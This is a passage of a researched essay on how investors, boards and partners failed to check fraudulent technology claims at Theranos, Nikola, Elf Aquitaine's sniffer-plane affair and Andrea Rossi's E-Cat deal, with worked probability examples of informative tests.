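| Who received the figure | When | Theranos's revenue for 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential investors | October 2014 | $120 million to $140 million, projected |
| A firm valuing Theranos's shares | October 2014 | About $1 million, projected |
| One potential investor | August 2015 | $108 million, presented as the actual result |
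| Theranos's own records | After the year ended | Little more than $100,000 |

The last two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. The August 2015 figure described a year that was already over, so it can't be defended as the kind of honest forecasting error that young companies often make. In October 2014, while investors were reading that Theranos would break even, Balwani was telling potential insurers that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

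When the Ninth Circuit considered whether the trial judge had allowed too much scientific testimony, it pointed out that the unreliability of the Theranos device was only one of several things Holmes had misrepresented. The others were the company's finances, its use of other makers' machines, its dealings with Walgreens and the military, and the supposed approval of the drug companies. An investor with no scientific training could have checked most of these.

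### A distinguished board with very few votes

Theranos's board was another reason to trust the company. By 2014 its directors included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, former defence secretary William Perry, former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist, retired admiral Gary Roughead and retired general James Mattis. The board also included Richard Kovacevich, who had run the bank Wells Fargo, Riley Bechtel, from his family's engineering company, and William Foege, who had directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency.

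Two members of the board had medical training. Frist had been a heart and lung transplant surgeon, and Foege was a physician and epidemiologist. But neither had made a career in laboratory medicine, the specialty that deals with whether an analyser gives accurate results, and a physician can interpret a blood test without knowing how to validate the machine that produced it.

The directors learned about the company largely through Holmes. According to the SEC, she and Balwani were its only senior managing executives, and she mainly handled dealings with the board. There was no finance chief or chief scientist of equal rank to give the directors a second account. Asking other employees might not have helped either, because Balwani had told laboratory staff to use code names for other companies' analysers in the computer system so that employees outside the laboratory wouldn't know about them.

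Still, the directors had some information that investors lacked. In June 2014 Holmes told one of them that she was thinking of ending the agreement with Safeway, but that autumn she was still presenting it to investors as a success. Mattis testified that the military never used the Edison on the battlefield or installed it on a medical evacuation aircraft, while investors testified that Holmes and Balwani had led them to believe that it had. An investor impressed by the general's presence on the board could have asked him whether the military was using the device.

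The directors also had very little power to act against Holmes. In early 2014 she persuaded the board and the shareholders to create a new class of shares, which carried 100 votes each and went only to her. The shareholders had only a few days to consider it. Afterwards Holmes owned just over half of the shares but held more than 99% of the votes, because everyone else's shares carried one vote each. She could remove any director, though the directors could still ask questions, commission an outside test or resign in public.

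A lack of votes doesn't fully explain why Theranos's boards failed to restrain Holmes, because an earlier board had been in a stronger position. In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou reports that in 2008 the directors decided to remove her as chief executive after two senior employees warned that her revenue forecasts were exaggerated. She talked the directors out of it at a single meeting, and the two employees soon left.

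The clearest warning reached the later board through a family connection. Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, worked at Theranos and told his grandfather in 2014 that the Edison was unreliable. Erika Cheung, a colleague from the laboratory, told him too. George Shultz believed Holmes instead. He probably saw this as the word of two people in their early twenties against that of a celebrated founder he knew well. As a director, he could have asked for the laboratory's records of how often the Edison failed its routine checks, rather than rely on either side's word.

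### What the laboratory staff could see

Cheung had joined Theranos straight from college. Part of her job was quality control, which meant running a sample of known concentration through the Edison machine before testing patients' blood and checking that the result fell within an acceptable range. She testified that about one in four of these checks failed across the system.

Balwani argued on appeal that only an expert should have been allowed to draw conclusions from this. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, borrowing the trial judge's toaster comparison. If several toasters of the same model keep burning the bread on normal settings, any user can conclude that something is wrong with the model. Cheung knew less about laboratory science than the Johns Hopkins experts who had praised Theranos to Walgreens in 2010, but she had run known samples through the machine.

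Theranos had a version of the comparison that Hopkins and Kevin Hunter had asked for. Mark Pandori, one of its laboratory directors, testified that the company ran the same proficiency tests on other makers' machines and then on its own. The results differed considerably, though he said it took an expert to appreciate how much. Another laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, also came to doubt the device, and testified that managers were unwilling to do proficiency testing properly. When staff reported their concerns to Holmes and Balwani at the time, the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the machine.

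Former employees told Carreyrou, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, what they knew, and his first article appeared in October 2015. Two years earlier the same newspaper had printed one of the flattering pieces in Theranos's binder. That piece relied on Holmes, whereas Carreyrou's sources had worked in her laboratory.

### The inspection

CMS, the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, inspected Theranos without warning in late 2015. In a report that Theranos received in early 2016, the agency concluded that the laboratory's practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Its inspectors had found quality-control failures in tests run on the Edison and on the modified commercial machines. The proficiency tests behind Theranos's certificate had not covered the Edison.

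Holmes's lawyers argued that the report contained no finding about whether the technology was accurate, and this does limit what the report can show. A badly run laboratory can get poor results from a good machine, which is how Holmes herself explained the failures.

The evidence about the machine came from Theranos's own review. In March 2016 the company brought in a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, mainly to respond to the inspectors. He reviewed the validation reports, the quality-control results from 2014 and 2015, and the pattern of patients' results. The resulting assessment found a possible effect on patients for every test the laboratory had reported from the Edison. Das testified that he found the device unsuitable for clinical use and that he told Holmes the instruments had apparently never worked properly. Theranos then voided all of its Edison results. CMS ordered the laboratories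 to close and banned Holmes and Balwani for two years from running a laboratory.

Das reached this conclusion largely from records that Theranos already had, many of which existed in 2014, when investors were looking at the binder. Unlike an inspector, an investor could not force the company to hand over these records, but one with $100 million to offer could have made access to them a condition of the deal.

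### The Mount Sinai comparison

In 2016, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York published the Phoenix study, which compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp. The 60 healthy adult volunteers bought the Theranos tests at retail outlets as ordinary customers, so the company couldn't choose the samples or quietly drop the difficult tests, as it had for investors.

Theranos reported results outside its normal range 1.6 times as often as the other two services did. All three tested the same healthy people, so the rates should have been similar, and many of the extra abnormal results were probably false alarms. The three services differed significantly on 15 of the 22 tests. Doctors use cholesterol results to decide who should take medication, and Theranos's weren't equivalent to the other services'.

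The study had no independently established correct result for any sample, so it could show that Theranos disagreed with the other laboratories but not which was right. Some of the variation came from the time of day and differences between people. The study also couldn't show how well a service detects disease, because it tested only sixty healthy volunteers in one city.

A less obvious limit is that the study didn't really test the Edison. Theranos ran its general chemistry tests, including cholesterol, on other companies' machines, so many of the differences probably came from using very small samples on analysers designed for larger ones. The study was a good check on what patients were buying, but an investor who wanted to know whether the Edison worked would still have needed to know which machine produced each result. It also came out several months after the Journal's first article,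 so it supported the case against Theranos more than it exposed the company.

### The verdicts and appeals

Holmes stood trial in late 2021 and Balwani in early 2022. Her jury convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three investors who had invested in 2014. It couldn't agree about three who had invested in late 2013, and it acquitted her of defrauding patients. Balwani's jury convicted him on all 12 counts, including those concerning patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million, including $397 million to 12 investors.

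In her 2018 settlement with the SEC, Holmes had already agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty and give up her voting control of Theranos, according to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018).

The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions, the sentences and the repayment order in February 2025. It accepted that the three laboratory directors had sometimes given expert opinions without the usual vetting, but found these errors harmless because all three would easily have qualified as experts. In Das's case, it also cited the weight of the other evidence against Holmes. Balwani asked for a rehearing, arguing among other things that prosecutors had failed to correct false testimony from two investors. On December 22, 2025, the court refused and amended its opinion to clarify that there was "ample evidence" to convict him even if prosecutors had failed to correct that testimony,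 as Atkins (2025) reported in *Full 9th Circ. Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec Balwani's Appeal*.

Balwani took the argument to the Supreme Court in June 2026, contending that the Ninth Circuit had used the wrong standard to review his claim about the testimony (Berg, 2026, *Balwani Takes Theranos Conviction Challenge To Justices*). The Court later declined to hear the case, so his conviction stands (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Holmes asked the Trump administration in January 2026 to shorten her sentence (ABC News, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*). In September she had approval to move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to Faheid (2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

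## Nikola: a truck that could not drive and the partners who vouched for it

Nikola, an American company founded in 2015 to make low-emission trucks, claimed that its first truck, the Nikola One, could drive. Anyone could judge that claim by eye, whereas investors in Theranos would have needed a laboratory to check whether its machine gave accurate results. Nikola abandoned the truck without ever getting it to move under its own power. The company still won the backing of the engineering firm Bosch, several well-known investors and, for a few weeks in 2020, General Motors.

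### The unveiling

Trevor Milton, Nikola's founder and chief executive, promised in 2016 to show a working truck that December. Nikola had designed it to run on natural gas, but in August Milton switched to hydrogen, which a fuel cell converts into electricity for the motors. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021) against Milton, the switch left too little time to finish the truck. A few weeks before the event, the chief engineer told Milton that the truck wouldn't work unless he postponed the event, but Milton went ahead anyway.

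On December 1 he told an audience of potential investors, suppliers and customers that the truck "fully functions and works" and was "not a pusher", meaning a show vehicle that moves only if people push it. The SEC listed what was wrong with it:

- It had no fuel cell and no hydrogen tanks.
- Its gearboxes were still in pieces, and some of the pieces hadn't arrived.
- Nobody had commissioned the turbine or the air compressor.
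- The controls for the vehicle as a whole were unfinished.
- The dashboard displays were ordinary tablets with no connection to the truck's systems.
- Everything electrical ran off a cord from an outside power source.

These were allegations, but a jury later convicted Milton of fraud after a trial that covered much of the same ground.

The stage hid most of this. Hindenburg Research's *Nikola*, a critical report from September 2020, quotes people who worked on the truck as saying that the crew winched it into place and ran the power cable up through the floor of the cab. Milton drew attention to the screens, the only part switched on, which workers had loaded the day before with mostly static web pages. An artist had stencilled "H2" on the bodywork, although the turbine inside was for natural gas. Milton also told the audience that a chain would keep people out of the seats, in case somebody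 drove the truck off the stage. This gave him a reason to keep visitors away from the controls and implied that the truck could be driven.

A guest who doubted Milton could have asked to see the truck roll forward a few feet. By June 2020, Milton had an answer for that too. When Bloomberg reported that month that the truck had been incomplete, he said Nikola could have driven it but hadn't thought it safe. Later that day he texted one of Nikola's directors that the share price had gone up after his response.

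### The video

Nikola did no more work on the Nikola One after the event. In early 2018 a truck parts maker wanted it for a commercial, so a trailer carried it to the location. According to the SEC, Milton was present when the crew towed the truck to the top of a slope and filmed it rolling down, which they did three times to get enough footage. He obtained the raw film, had an employee cut a short clip from it, and approved a version that ran at two to three times the real speed.

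Nikola posted the clip on January 25, 2018, with the words "Behold, the Nikola One in motion" and a claim that its trucks would outperform any other semi-truck in acceleration, stopping and everything else. Trade publications described the footage as road testing, and Nikola played it at a ceremony where the governor of Arizona announced that the company would build its factory in the state.

The clip was worthless as evidence that the truck could drive, since anything with wheels could have moved the same way. At least one experienced viewer, Mark Russell, suspected this. He was then at Worthington Industries, a manufacturer that had invested in Nikola, and despite his doubts he later joined Nikola and became its chief executive. He told lawyers in 2020 that he had thought the video "smelled funny".

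### What VectoIQ checked

A company going public usually sells its shares through investment banks, which examine its claims first. Nikola instead merged with VectoIQ, a special purpose acquisition company, or SPAC. A SPAC is a listed company with no business of its own that raises money from the public and then looks for a private company to merge with. VectoIQ had raised $230 million in May 2018 and had two years to find a company or return the money. Its chief executive was Steve Girsky, a former vice chairman of General Motors.

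Bankers suggested Nikola to VectoIQ in the week of November 18, 2019, when VectoIQ had six months left to complete a merger. The best record of what followed is the *Second Amended Complaint* (2023), which the law firm Cohen Milstein filed for shareholders who sued over the merger. It presents one side of the case, but it quotes at length from the proxy statement that VectoIQ sent its shareholders before they voted.

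According to the proxy statement, managers of the two companies met at Nikola's Phoenix headquarters in the week of November 25. VectoIQ assembled experts on vehicle development, electrification, fuel cells, software, connectivity and manufacturing. The week after, it held a technical due diligence call with Nikola and asked industry experts about the market for electric and hydrogen trucks. The companies signed a letter of intent on December 24 and a binding agreement on March 2, 2020.

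Girsky described a larger effort in an August 2020 webcast. "We showed up with an army of people to due diligence this thing," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-GM Executive Moonlights as Matchmaker in Deal With Startup Nikola* (2020). Both accounts could be true, since many experts could have joined a call. But the passages that the shareholders quoted don't mention a test drive, measurements or a part sent to an outside laboratory.

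VectoIQ's experts may have done some of this, and by then Nikola had a newer prototype for them to try, the Nikola Two, which could drive. Bosch had apparently built most of it. The state of the Nikola One therefore mattered to VectoIQ less as evidence about the product than about Milton, who was still describing plans as achievements. On December 2, 2019, the week of the technical call, he said that the hydrogen station at headquarters could produce more than 1,000 kilograms a day. VectoIQ's managers had been at headquarters the week before. Nikola had never produced any hydrogen, and the proxy statement, which Milton and Girsky both signed, said the station was for storing and dispensing it. Anyone who compared the proxy statement with Milton's interviews could have seen the discrepancy.

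Haste explains only part of this. According to the shareholders' complaint, a November 2019 presentation by VectoIQ listed quick due diligence as an advantage of merging with a SPAC. But about 15 weeks passed between the bankers' suggestion and the binding agreement, longer than the average venture capital deal takes.

VectoIQ's founders also had a strong reason not to find a problem. They had paid $25,000 for 5.75 million shares that would become worthless unless VectoIQ merged with another company. If they had merged with a company whose shares soon fell to $2, their shares would still have been worth $11.5 million, while an ordinary shareholder would have lost about $8 a share compared with taking the money back. The price rose instead, and two weeks after the merger closed in June 2020, Girsky's holding was worth about $119 million. This incentive doesn't show that he overlooked anything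 on purpose. He said he had put his reputation on the line, and he may well have believed in the company.

The board's stated reasons for the merger show how much it relied on other people's judgment. One was that Nikola's partnerships with industry leaders reduced the risk that its technology would fail. Another was that Nikola had more than $10 billion of advance orders, which customers could cancel. *Nikola, which went public via a SPAC, is accused of deception* (Shen, 2020) reports that Fidelity and ValueAct, two large investment firms, supported the merger with a $525 million share purchase. Later investors could then rely on those firms' reputations too.

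### What General Motors risked

On September 8, 2020, General Motors announced that it would take a stake of about 11% in Nikola, worth $2 billion. Girsky had brought Nikola to the attention of GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, according to Bloomberg's sources.

GM would pay no cash for the shares. Instead, it would engineer and build the Badger, a pickup truck that Nikola had announced in February, and supply batteries and fuel cells. Nikola would reimburse up to $700 million of GM's costs and pay for the technology. GM would keep 80% of the electric vehicle credits and could start selling its shares before it had built any Badgers. Bloomberg reported that GM went ahead after concluding that the deal had no financial downside.

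GM could accept these terms whether or not Nikola's technology worked, because the Badger would use hardly any of it. The pickup would use GM's electric platform and components, except possibly for Nikola's infotainment system. According to Cohen Milstein, nobody at GM ever saw Nikola's Badger prototypes. This makes sense, because GM was being paid to use its own engineering rather than buying Nikola's.

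Investors read the deal differently, and Nikola's shares jumped. But if GM would have signed whether or not Nikola's technology worked, its signature was almost no evidence about the technology. The deal's public terms contained the information that might have changed an investor's mind.

GM's main risk was to its reputation. On September 14, four days after Hindenburg accused Nikola of fraud, Barra told an investor conference that GM had "a very capable team that has done appropriate diligence". This was probably true in a narrow sense, since a team asked how much money GM could lose on the deal could have correctly answered "very little". Barra didn't say whether anyone had checked Milton's claims. Bloomberg's June article about the Nikola One had given GM some warning that they needed checking. Milton had also said in February that he had been working on the pickup for years, but Russell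 told investors in August that Nikola had no plans to make one a year earlier.

### The short seller's report

Hindenburg Research is a short seller, meaning it bets against companies' shares and makes money when their prices fall. It published its report on Nikola on September 10, 2020, two days after the GM announcement, and disclosed at the top and bottom of the report that it had bet against Nikola's shares.

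Its evidence on the Nikola One came largely from insiders. Former employees and business partners supplied text messages, emails, recorded calls and behind-the-scenes photographs, including one of the power cable. In texts about the video, a former employee who had spoken to Nikola's chief engineer said that the company had towed the truck up a hill and let it roll.

Hindenburg also found the road, a straight two-mile stretch near Grantsville, Utah, with a steady 3% slope. An investigator put an SUV in neutral at the top and let it go. It reached 56 miles an hour and rolled about 2.1 miles. This is the best-known part of the report, but on its own it proves only that the truck could have rolled down the hill without power. The evidence that it did was second-hand, from text messages, and the SUV test made them easier to believe.

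Much of the rest came from public sources. Nikola hired the law firm Kirkland & Ellis to investigate, and in February 2021 the company conceded that nine statements had been wholly or partly inaccurate when made. Bloomberg Government's *Nikola Probe Finds Some of Founder's Claims Were 'Inaccurate'* attributed seven of them to Milton and two to the company. The table compares Hindenburg's evidence with what Nikola's review and the SEC later concluded.

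| Claim by Milton or Nikola | Hindenburg's evidence | Who later found it false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The Nikola One was fully functioning | Video of the event, insiders' photographs and emails | Nikola's review and the SEC |
| The truck was "in motion" | A former employee's texts, a visit to the road | Nikola's review and the SEC |
| Solar panels on the headquarters roof were producing power | Satellite pictures, a local news article | Nikola's review |
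| Nikola was producing cheap hydrogen | Milton's own admission in a July 2020 interview | Nikola's review and the SEC |
| Nikola made all major components itself | A taped-over label in Nikola's video, a text to the supplier | Nikola's review and the SEC |
| Five trucks were coming off a German assembly line | A phone call to Bosch | Nikola's review |
| Nikola owned natural gas wells | Archived web pages, company filings | Nikola's review |

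These admissions are more credible because Nikola had first hired Kirkland & Ellis to consider legal action against Hindenburg. By February, though, Milton had left, and the company could benefit from blaming him. The law firm had looked only at allegations in Hindenburg's report, so it is unsurprising that all nine statements had appeared there, as KION, a local broadcaster, pointed out.

A short seller can profit from a false accusation if the market believes it, and Hindenburg did leave out some facts that helped Milton. It accused him of inflating a contract between his earlier company, dHybrid, and a trucking firm from $16 million to $250 million. Nikola replied that the contract also gave the customer an option on another 11,700 systems at $20,000 each, or $234 million, which accounts for the difference. Milton was still wrong to describe an option as a signed order, but he hadn't invented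 the figure. Bosch also complained that Hindenburg had quoted its employee out of context.

Readers of such a report don't have to trust its author, however, if they can check the evidence themselves. Anybody could look at the satellite pictures or time the video in which Milton said the Nikola Two went from 0 to 60 in under five seconds (Hindenburg timed it at more than ten). This is the main difference from Theranos, which could block the most important check by withholding its device. Nikola couldn't control the road, the view of its roof or whether its suppliers answered the phone. It did try to limit what people said by requiring visitors, and even the actors in the truck commercial, to sign confidentiality agreements. Insiders were still essential for checking the Nikola One itself, because only someone who had worked on the truck could say what was missing under the bodywork.

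The public record also included an earlier check that had worked. A company called sPower signed preliminary terms to buy dHybrid in May 2012 and withdrew a month later, saying that its due diligence had found serious misrepresentations. sPower then sued, alleging that dHybrid hadn't finished developing its fuel system, had overstated how well the system performed in five trucks and had filled gaps in the data with its own assumptions. These were one side's claims, but they had been in court files for seven years when VectoIQ's managers went to Phoenix, and they were a good reason to ask Milton for raw data.

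### Whether "in motion" meant driving

Nikola published a reply on September 14, reproduced in Fleet.ie's *Nikola Sets the Record Straight on False and Misleading Short Seller Report*. Nikola said that a third party had filmed the video, and that it had called the truck "in motion" but never said it was moving "under its own propulsion". Fox Business' *Nikola Motors issues response to short-seller's 'fraud' claim* noted that the company didn't deny how the video was made.

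The point about wording is correct, and Hindenburg had already conceded it. A buyer as suspicious as those in Grossman's model would have taken "in motion" as the most that Nikola could truthfully say and concluded that the truck couldn't drive. But Milton had told the public in 2016 that the truck was fully functioning. Viewers who remembered this had no reason to check what the caption left out, and the post's claim about acceleration encouraged them to assume the truck was moving under its own power.

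The third party's role is also a weak defense for Nikola, because Nikola made its own clip from the footage and sped it up. Nikola's lawyers later concluded that the video gave the impression that the truck was driven.

In its reply, Nikola said that the Nikola One shown at the unveiling was not a pusher, because a pusher is not designed to move by itself and the Nikola One was. But Milton had defined the word differently in an interview at the 2016 event, as a vehicle "that they just push and it doesn't move", and the Nikola One fits that description. Nikola also said that the gearbox had worked in a bench test before installation, while the SEC said that the gearboxes were still unassembled at the time of the show. Nikola admitted that it had decided not to spend the money needed to make the truck drive.

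Nikola also argued that anyone who invested while it was private had known what the truck could do. This may be partly true. Its chief financial officer told Kirkland & Ellis that the company had been honest with institutional investors about buying its battery cells from outside suppliers, while Milton was making grander claims to the public. But this argument weakens another part of Nikola's reply, which cited "extensive due diligence processes" by Bosch, the investors Hanwha and ValueAct, the truck maker CNH Industrial, VectoIQ and GM. If these professionals knew that the truck couldn't drive and invested for other reasons, their investment was no evidence to the public that it could. The six checks also weren't independent, because VectoIQ's board had cited the earlier partners as a reason for confidence, and GM had come to Nikola through Girsky. The video stayed online until September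 2020, months after the public could first buy the shares.

### What happened to Nikola and Milton

The shares fell for two days after the report and lost everything they had gained from the GM announcement, according to Fortune (2020). Milton resigned on September 20, and the board made Girsky chairman.

GM Authority's *General Motors To Continue Discussions With Nikola Amid Controversy* (2020) reported that GM hadn't yet completed its deal and that either side could walk away if it wasn't final by December 3. In November GM gave up the stake and kept only a preliminary agreement to supply technology, according to a news story reposted by CIMPLE. GM had been right that it had little money at risk. Still, Timothy O'Brien of Bloomberg Opinion was troubled that GM and its board didn't seem to have properly reviewed what went wrong, according to InsideEVs' *Bloomberg Opinion Editor Thinks Mary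 Barra Owes Explanations On Nikola*.

Nikola agreed in December 2021 to pay a $125 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC's *Nikola Corporation to Pay $125 Million to Resolve Fraud Charges* (2021). The SEC found that Nikola was responsible for Milton's statements and had also misled investors itself about matters such as its prototypes' refueling time and the risks and benefits of the GM partnership.

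In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Milton of one count of securities fraud and two of wire fraud. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison in December 2023, but he remained free while he appealed. Nikola filed for bankruptcy in February 2025. The following month President Trump pardoned Milton, which spared him prison but involved no new evidence about the truck.

No trial decided whether VectoIQ's checks were adequate. In April 2024 a Delaware judge let eight of the shareholders' 15 claims go ahead, including some against VectoIQ's insiders, according to Law360's *Nikola Investors' SPAC Fraud Suit Moves Ahead* (2024). The claims the parties settled included one that VectoIQ's directors had failed to do adequate due diligence, according to Cohen Milstein's *Stipulation of Settlement* (2025). In November 2025 the same judge approved a separate $27.45 million settlement of claims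 shareholders had brought on Nikola's behalf, of which Milton was to pay $2.5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nikola Corp., Trevor Milton Settle Fraud Claims for $27 Million* (2025).

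## Two energy inventions tested on the inventors' terms

The French oil company Elf Aquitaine and the American company Industrial Heat each paid for an invention they meant to use, so unlike General Motors in its deal with Nikola, they had to care whether the technology worked. Both had engineers and ran tests, some of which lasted months, but the inventors set most of the conditions.

### The aircraft that found known oil fields

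Aldo Bonassoli, an Italian telephone-company electrician, and Alain de Villegas, a Belgian count, began in the 1960s with a machine to desalinate seawater. When that didn't work as expected, they turned to a machine for finding underground water, which failed its trials in Spain. After oil prices quadrupled following the war of October 1973, de Villegas announced that the machine could find oil too. An Italian investor, Carlo Pesenti, paid for survey flights over Zululand in South Africa. He dropped out over the cost by the end of 1975, and a well drilled there eventually reached 6,000 metres without finding oil.

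In 1976 the two men took the invention, now a pair of devices, to Elf. Delta was supposed to detect oil reserves from an aircraft and print a report, and Omega was supposed to map them from closer up and show the result on a television screen. Bonassoli said the devices worked by detecting gravity waves and could also find submarines. He refused to demonstrate them in front of scientists, who he said might steal his ideas.

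Elf accepted this condition. From April 30 to May 7, 1976, its officials flew over known oil fields in a transport plane, with the devices behind curtains. Lights flashed, lines appeared on the screen, and the devices produced a map that looked almost identical to published exploration reports. Pierre Guillaumat, Elf's founder, was convinced. That May the company signed a contract for 200 million Swiss francs (about $80 million) for two years' exclusive use while it tested the devices. A second contract, for another 250 million francs plus expenses, followed in 1978.

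The secrecy soon extended beyond the curtains. Elf's managers apparently signed without telling the company's civilian board. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing learned of the project in June 1976, and his prime minister, Raymond Barre, later waived currency rules so that the money could go to a Swiss bank. The government treated the matter as a military secret. Elf also had commercial reasons for silence, since it had little oil of its own and a rival who heard about the devices might have tried to buy them. The secrecy kept away the geologists and physicists who could have questioned Bonassoli.

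Elf could have respected Bonassoli's worry about theft by leaving the curtains closed, and still chosen a route over ground that its geologists understood and he had never seen described. Instead, its staff gave him earlier studies of the fields that the plane was about to fly over. He copied them by hand and fed the copies back through the machine. The managers who had supplied the studies were more impressed the more closely the machine's output matched them.

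Drilling was a fairer test, because nobody knew beforehand what was under the ground. Elf drilled at spots the devices had indicated, and every well was dry. Bonassoli said the device seemed to be "too accurate" and needed more development, and his contacts at Elf stayed confident.

Ordinary exploration often fails too, so a single dry well is weak evidence against the device, but several are strong evidence if someone counts them. If a working device would find oil four times out of five and a useless one would find it by luck one time in ten, three dry wells would lower a manager's confidence that the device works from 90% to about 9%. This calculation requires the manager to decide in advance how often a working device should succeed. Elf instead let the inventor explain each failure afterwards, and an excuse such as a need for fine tuning can explain any number of dry wells.

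### Horowitz's ruler

Albin Chalandon, Guillaumat's successor, supported the project at first, but then went through its documents and found that the tests had produced no usable results. In May 1979 he arranged for Jules Horowitz, head of research and development at France's atomic energy agency, to visit the laboratory and examine Omega.

Without asking to look inside the machine, Horowitz asked Bonassoli which everyday objects it could detect through a wall. After two failed attempts, Bonassoli agreed that it could easily detect a metal ruler. Horowitz took the ruler behind the wall and, out of sight, bent it into an L. Bonassoli switched on the machine, which printed a sheet with a short straight line on it. Horowitz then came back and held up the bent ruler.

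If Horowitz had left the ruler straight, the printed line would not have shown whether the machine worked, because a fake could print the same line if its operator knew there was a ruler behind the wall. Horowitz bent the ruler while the operator believed it was still straight, and the machine printed a straight line. Suppose that a working machine would miss the bend one time in a hundred, and that a fake would miss it 99 times in a hundred. Someone who was 90% sure that the machine worked should then have dropped to about 8% after this one printout.

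The years of flights over known fields could not have had that effect, and more of them would have added almost nothing, because Bonassoli always knew the answer beforehand. The ruler test was also hard to explain away, because Bonassoli was operating his own machine in his own laboratory on an object he had agreed it could detect. He couldn't blame the geology or an untrained user, and since Horowitz had left the cabinet shut, he couldn't complain that anyone had threatened his secret.

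Work still continued for a few weeks. In June another demonstration showed that Omega was displaying pictures projected from inside the box, and investigators found a photocopier in one of the cabinets. Bonassoli said the real secret was in a component locked in a box, which he refused to open. Elf never finished paying for the second contract, but it had spent more than $150 million.

The public didn't hear of it for another four years, until December 1983. François Giquel, who was auditing Elf for the state audit court in 1979, noticed that accounts that normally held about 3 million francs had grown to hundreds of millions. Giscard d'Estaing personally swore him to secrecy, and in 1982 the head of the court shredded documents about the case.

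### Payments tied to a referee's certificate

Andrea Rossi, an Italian entrepreneur, claimed that his Energy Catalyzer, or E-Cat, made heat from nickel powder and hydrogen through a low-energy nuclear reaction, one that would occur at temperatures far below those physicists think fusion needs. Electric coils started the reactor, which was then supposed to give out several times as much energy as it took in. Engineers call the ratio of energy output to input the coefficient of performance. An ordinary electric heater has a coefficient of 1 because it turns all its electricity into heat.

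The American investor Thomas Darden and a colleague formed Industrial Heat in October 2012 and licensed the E-Cat the same week. The price was $100.5 million in three payments, according to the *Civil Complaint & Demand for Jury Trial* (2016) that Rossi and his company, Leonardo Corporation, filed when the deal broke down. Industrial Heat would pay $1.5 million on signing, $10 million after a successful 24-hour test, and $89 million after a plant had run at the required level for 350 days.

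Almost 90% of the money depended on a year of results, which made the contract look much safer than the ones Theranos's partners signed. But under the contract, the plant passed the first test when an "expert responsible for validation" certified that it had, so Industrial Heat was relying on that expert's judgment.

The referee was an Italian engineer, Fabio Penon. Rossi said the two sides had selected him together. According to Industrial Heat's *Answer and Additional Defenses* (2016), its reply to the suit, Penon was Rossi's friend and colleague, and Rossi had made sure Penon got the job. Industrial Heat said it had asked for "one of the big testing companies" to work alongside Penon, and Rossi had objected that this would "create big problems" for him. No court ever fully tested either side's allegations, although Industrial Heat attached emails to support some of its own. If Rossi did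 object, secrecy was a poor reason, because a testing company can measure the electricity going in and the heat coming out without opening the reactor.

The first test took place in Ferrara, Italy, on April 30 and May 1, 2013. The original contract called for testing the whole plant. A week before the test, Rossi said Italian law didn't allow this without a permit, so the parties agreed on 30 reactors. Just before the start, he reduced the number to 18. Industrial Heat says the run lasted 23 and a half hours instead of 24, and that nobody measured the flow of heated fluid, although the protocol required it. Rossi maintained that Penon had followed the agreed protocol. Penon reported a coefficient of 10.85. Industrial Heat had people at the site who could count the reactors, but its $10 million still went to Rossi in June.

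Industrial Heat also had an unusual warning from Rossi himself. In September 2012, about six weeks before the contract, he wrote to his prospective American partners about Hydro Fusion, a European company that wanted a licence. He said he had got out of that deal by inviting Hydro Fusion to a test and spoiling it: "I made the test abort, maintaining the temperatures below the starting limit." Industrial Heat later said that this hadn't seemed significant, because it wasn't competing with Hydro Fusion for the same countries. But Rossi had told a buyer that he would fix the outcome of a test when it suited him. Although he had fixed that test to fail, a buyer who reads such an email should want somebody else to run the tests.

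Earlier, from 2001 to 2003, Rossi had worked under a US Army contract on a device for turning heat into electricity. In testing, it achieved about a thousandth of the performance claimed for it.

### What the university scientists measured

When Industrial Heat's representatives arrived in Ferrara, Rossi gave them a favourable report by seven authors, most of them from universities in Bologna, Uppsala and Stockholm. For the report, *Indication of anomalous heat energy production in a reactor device*, Levi, Foschi and colleagues (2013) used thermal cameras to record the heat from E-Cat reactors every second. One reactor had a coefficient of performance of 5.6, which they noted might be too high, and another had 2.6 or 2.9. They concluded that even on the most cautious assumptions, the fuel held ten times as much energy as any conventional source.

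They had also run the second reactor without its active powder and found no extra heat. This is a proper control for faults that would have affected both runs equally. It could still have missed a fault present only in the live run, such as electricity that the meters missed or a camera error that grows as the reactor gets hotter.

Thermal cameras detect infrared light, and the user must convert the reading into a temperature by assuming how readily the surface emits radiation. The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if the estimate of that temperature is 10% too high, the calculated heat is 46% too high. If the estimate is a third too high, an ordinary heater with a coefficient of 1 will appear to have a coefficient of about 3.2.

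Two nuclear physicists at Uppsala University, where four of the seven authors worked, replied in *Comments on the report "Indications of anomalous heat energy production"* (Ericsson and Pomp, 2013). They said that the circumstances and the people involved made the test "far from being an independent one", and that the reported facts often didn't support the claims. They added that the results would need new physics in several areas at once, including a fusion-like process that gave off no radiation and materials with extreme properties. They thought a measurement problem was much more likely.

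That last argument concerns the starting probability. If an observer gives a claim one chance in 10,000 before any test, a success with a likelihood ratio of 19, as in a good blind test, raises that probability only to about one in 500. People who already thought such reactions possible started from a higher figure, which is partly why the same report persuaded some readers and not others. Industrial Heat, which Darden had set up to invest in this field, was hopeful. The company says that no criticism of the report had appeared when Rossi handed it over, which is probably true, because Ericsson and Pomp's reply dates from June.

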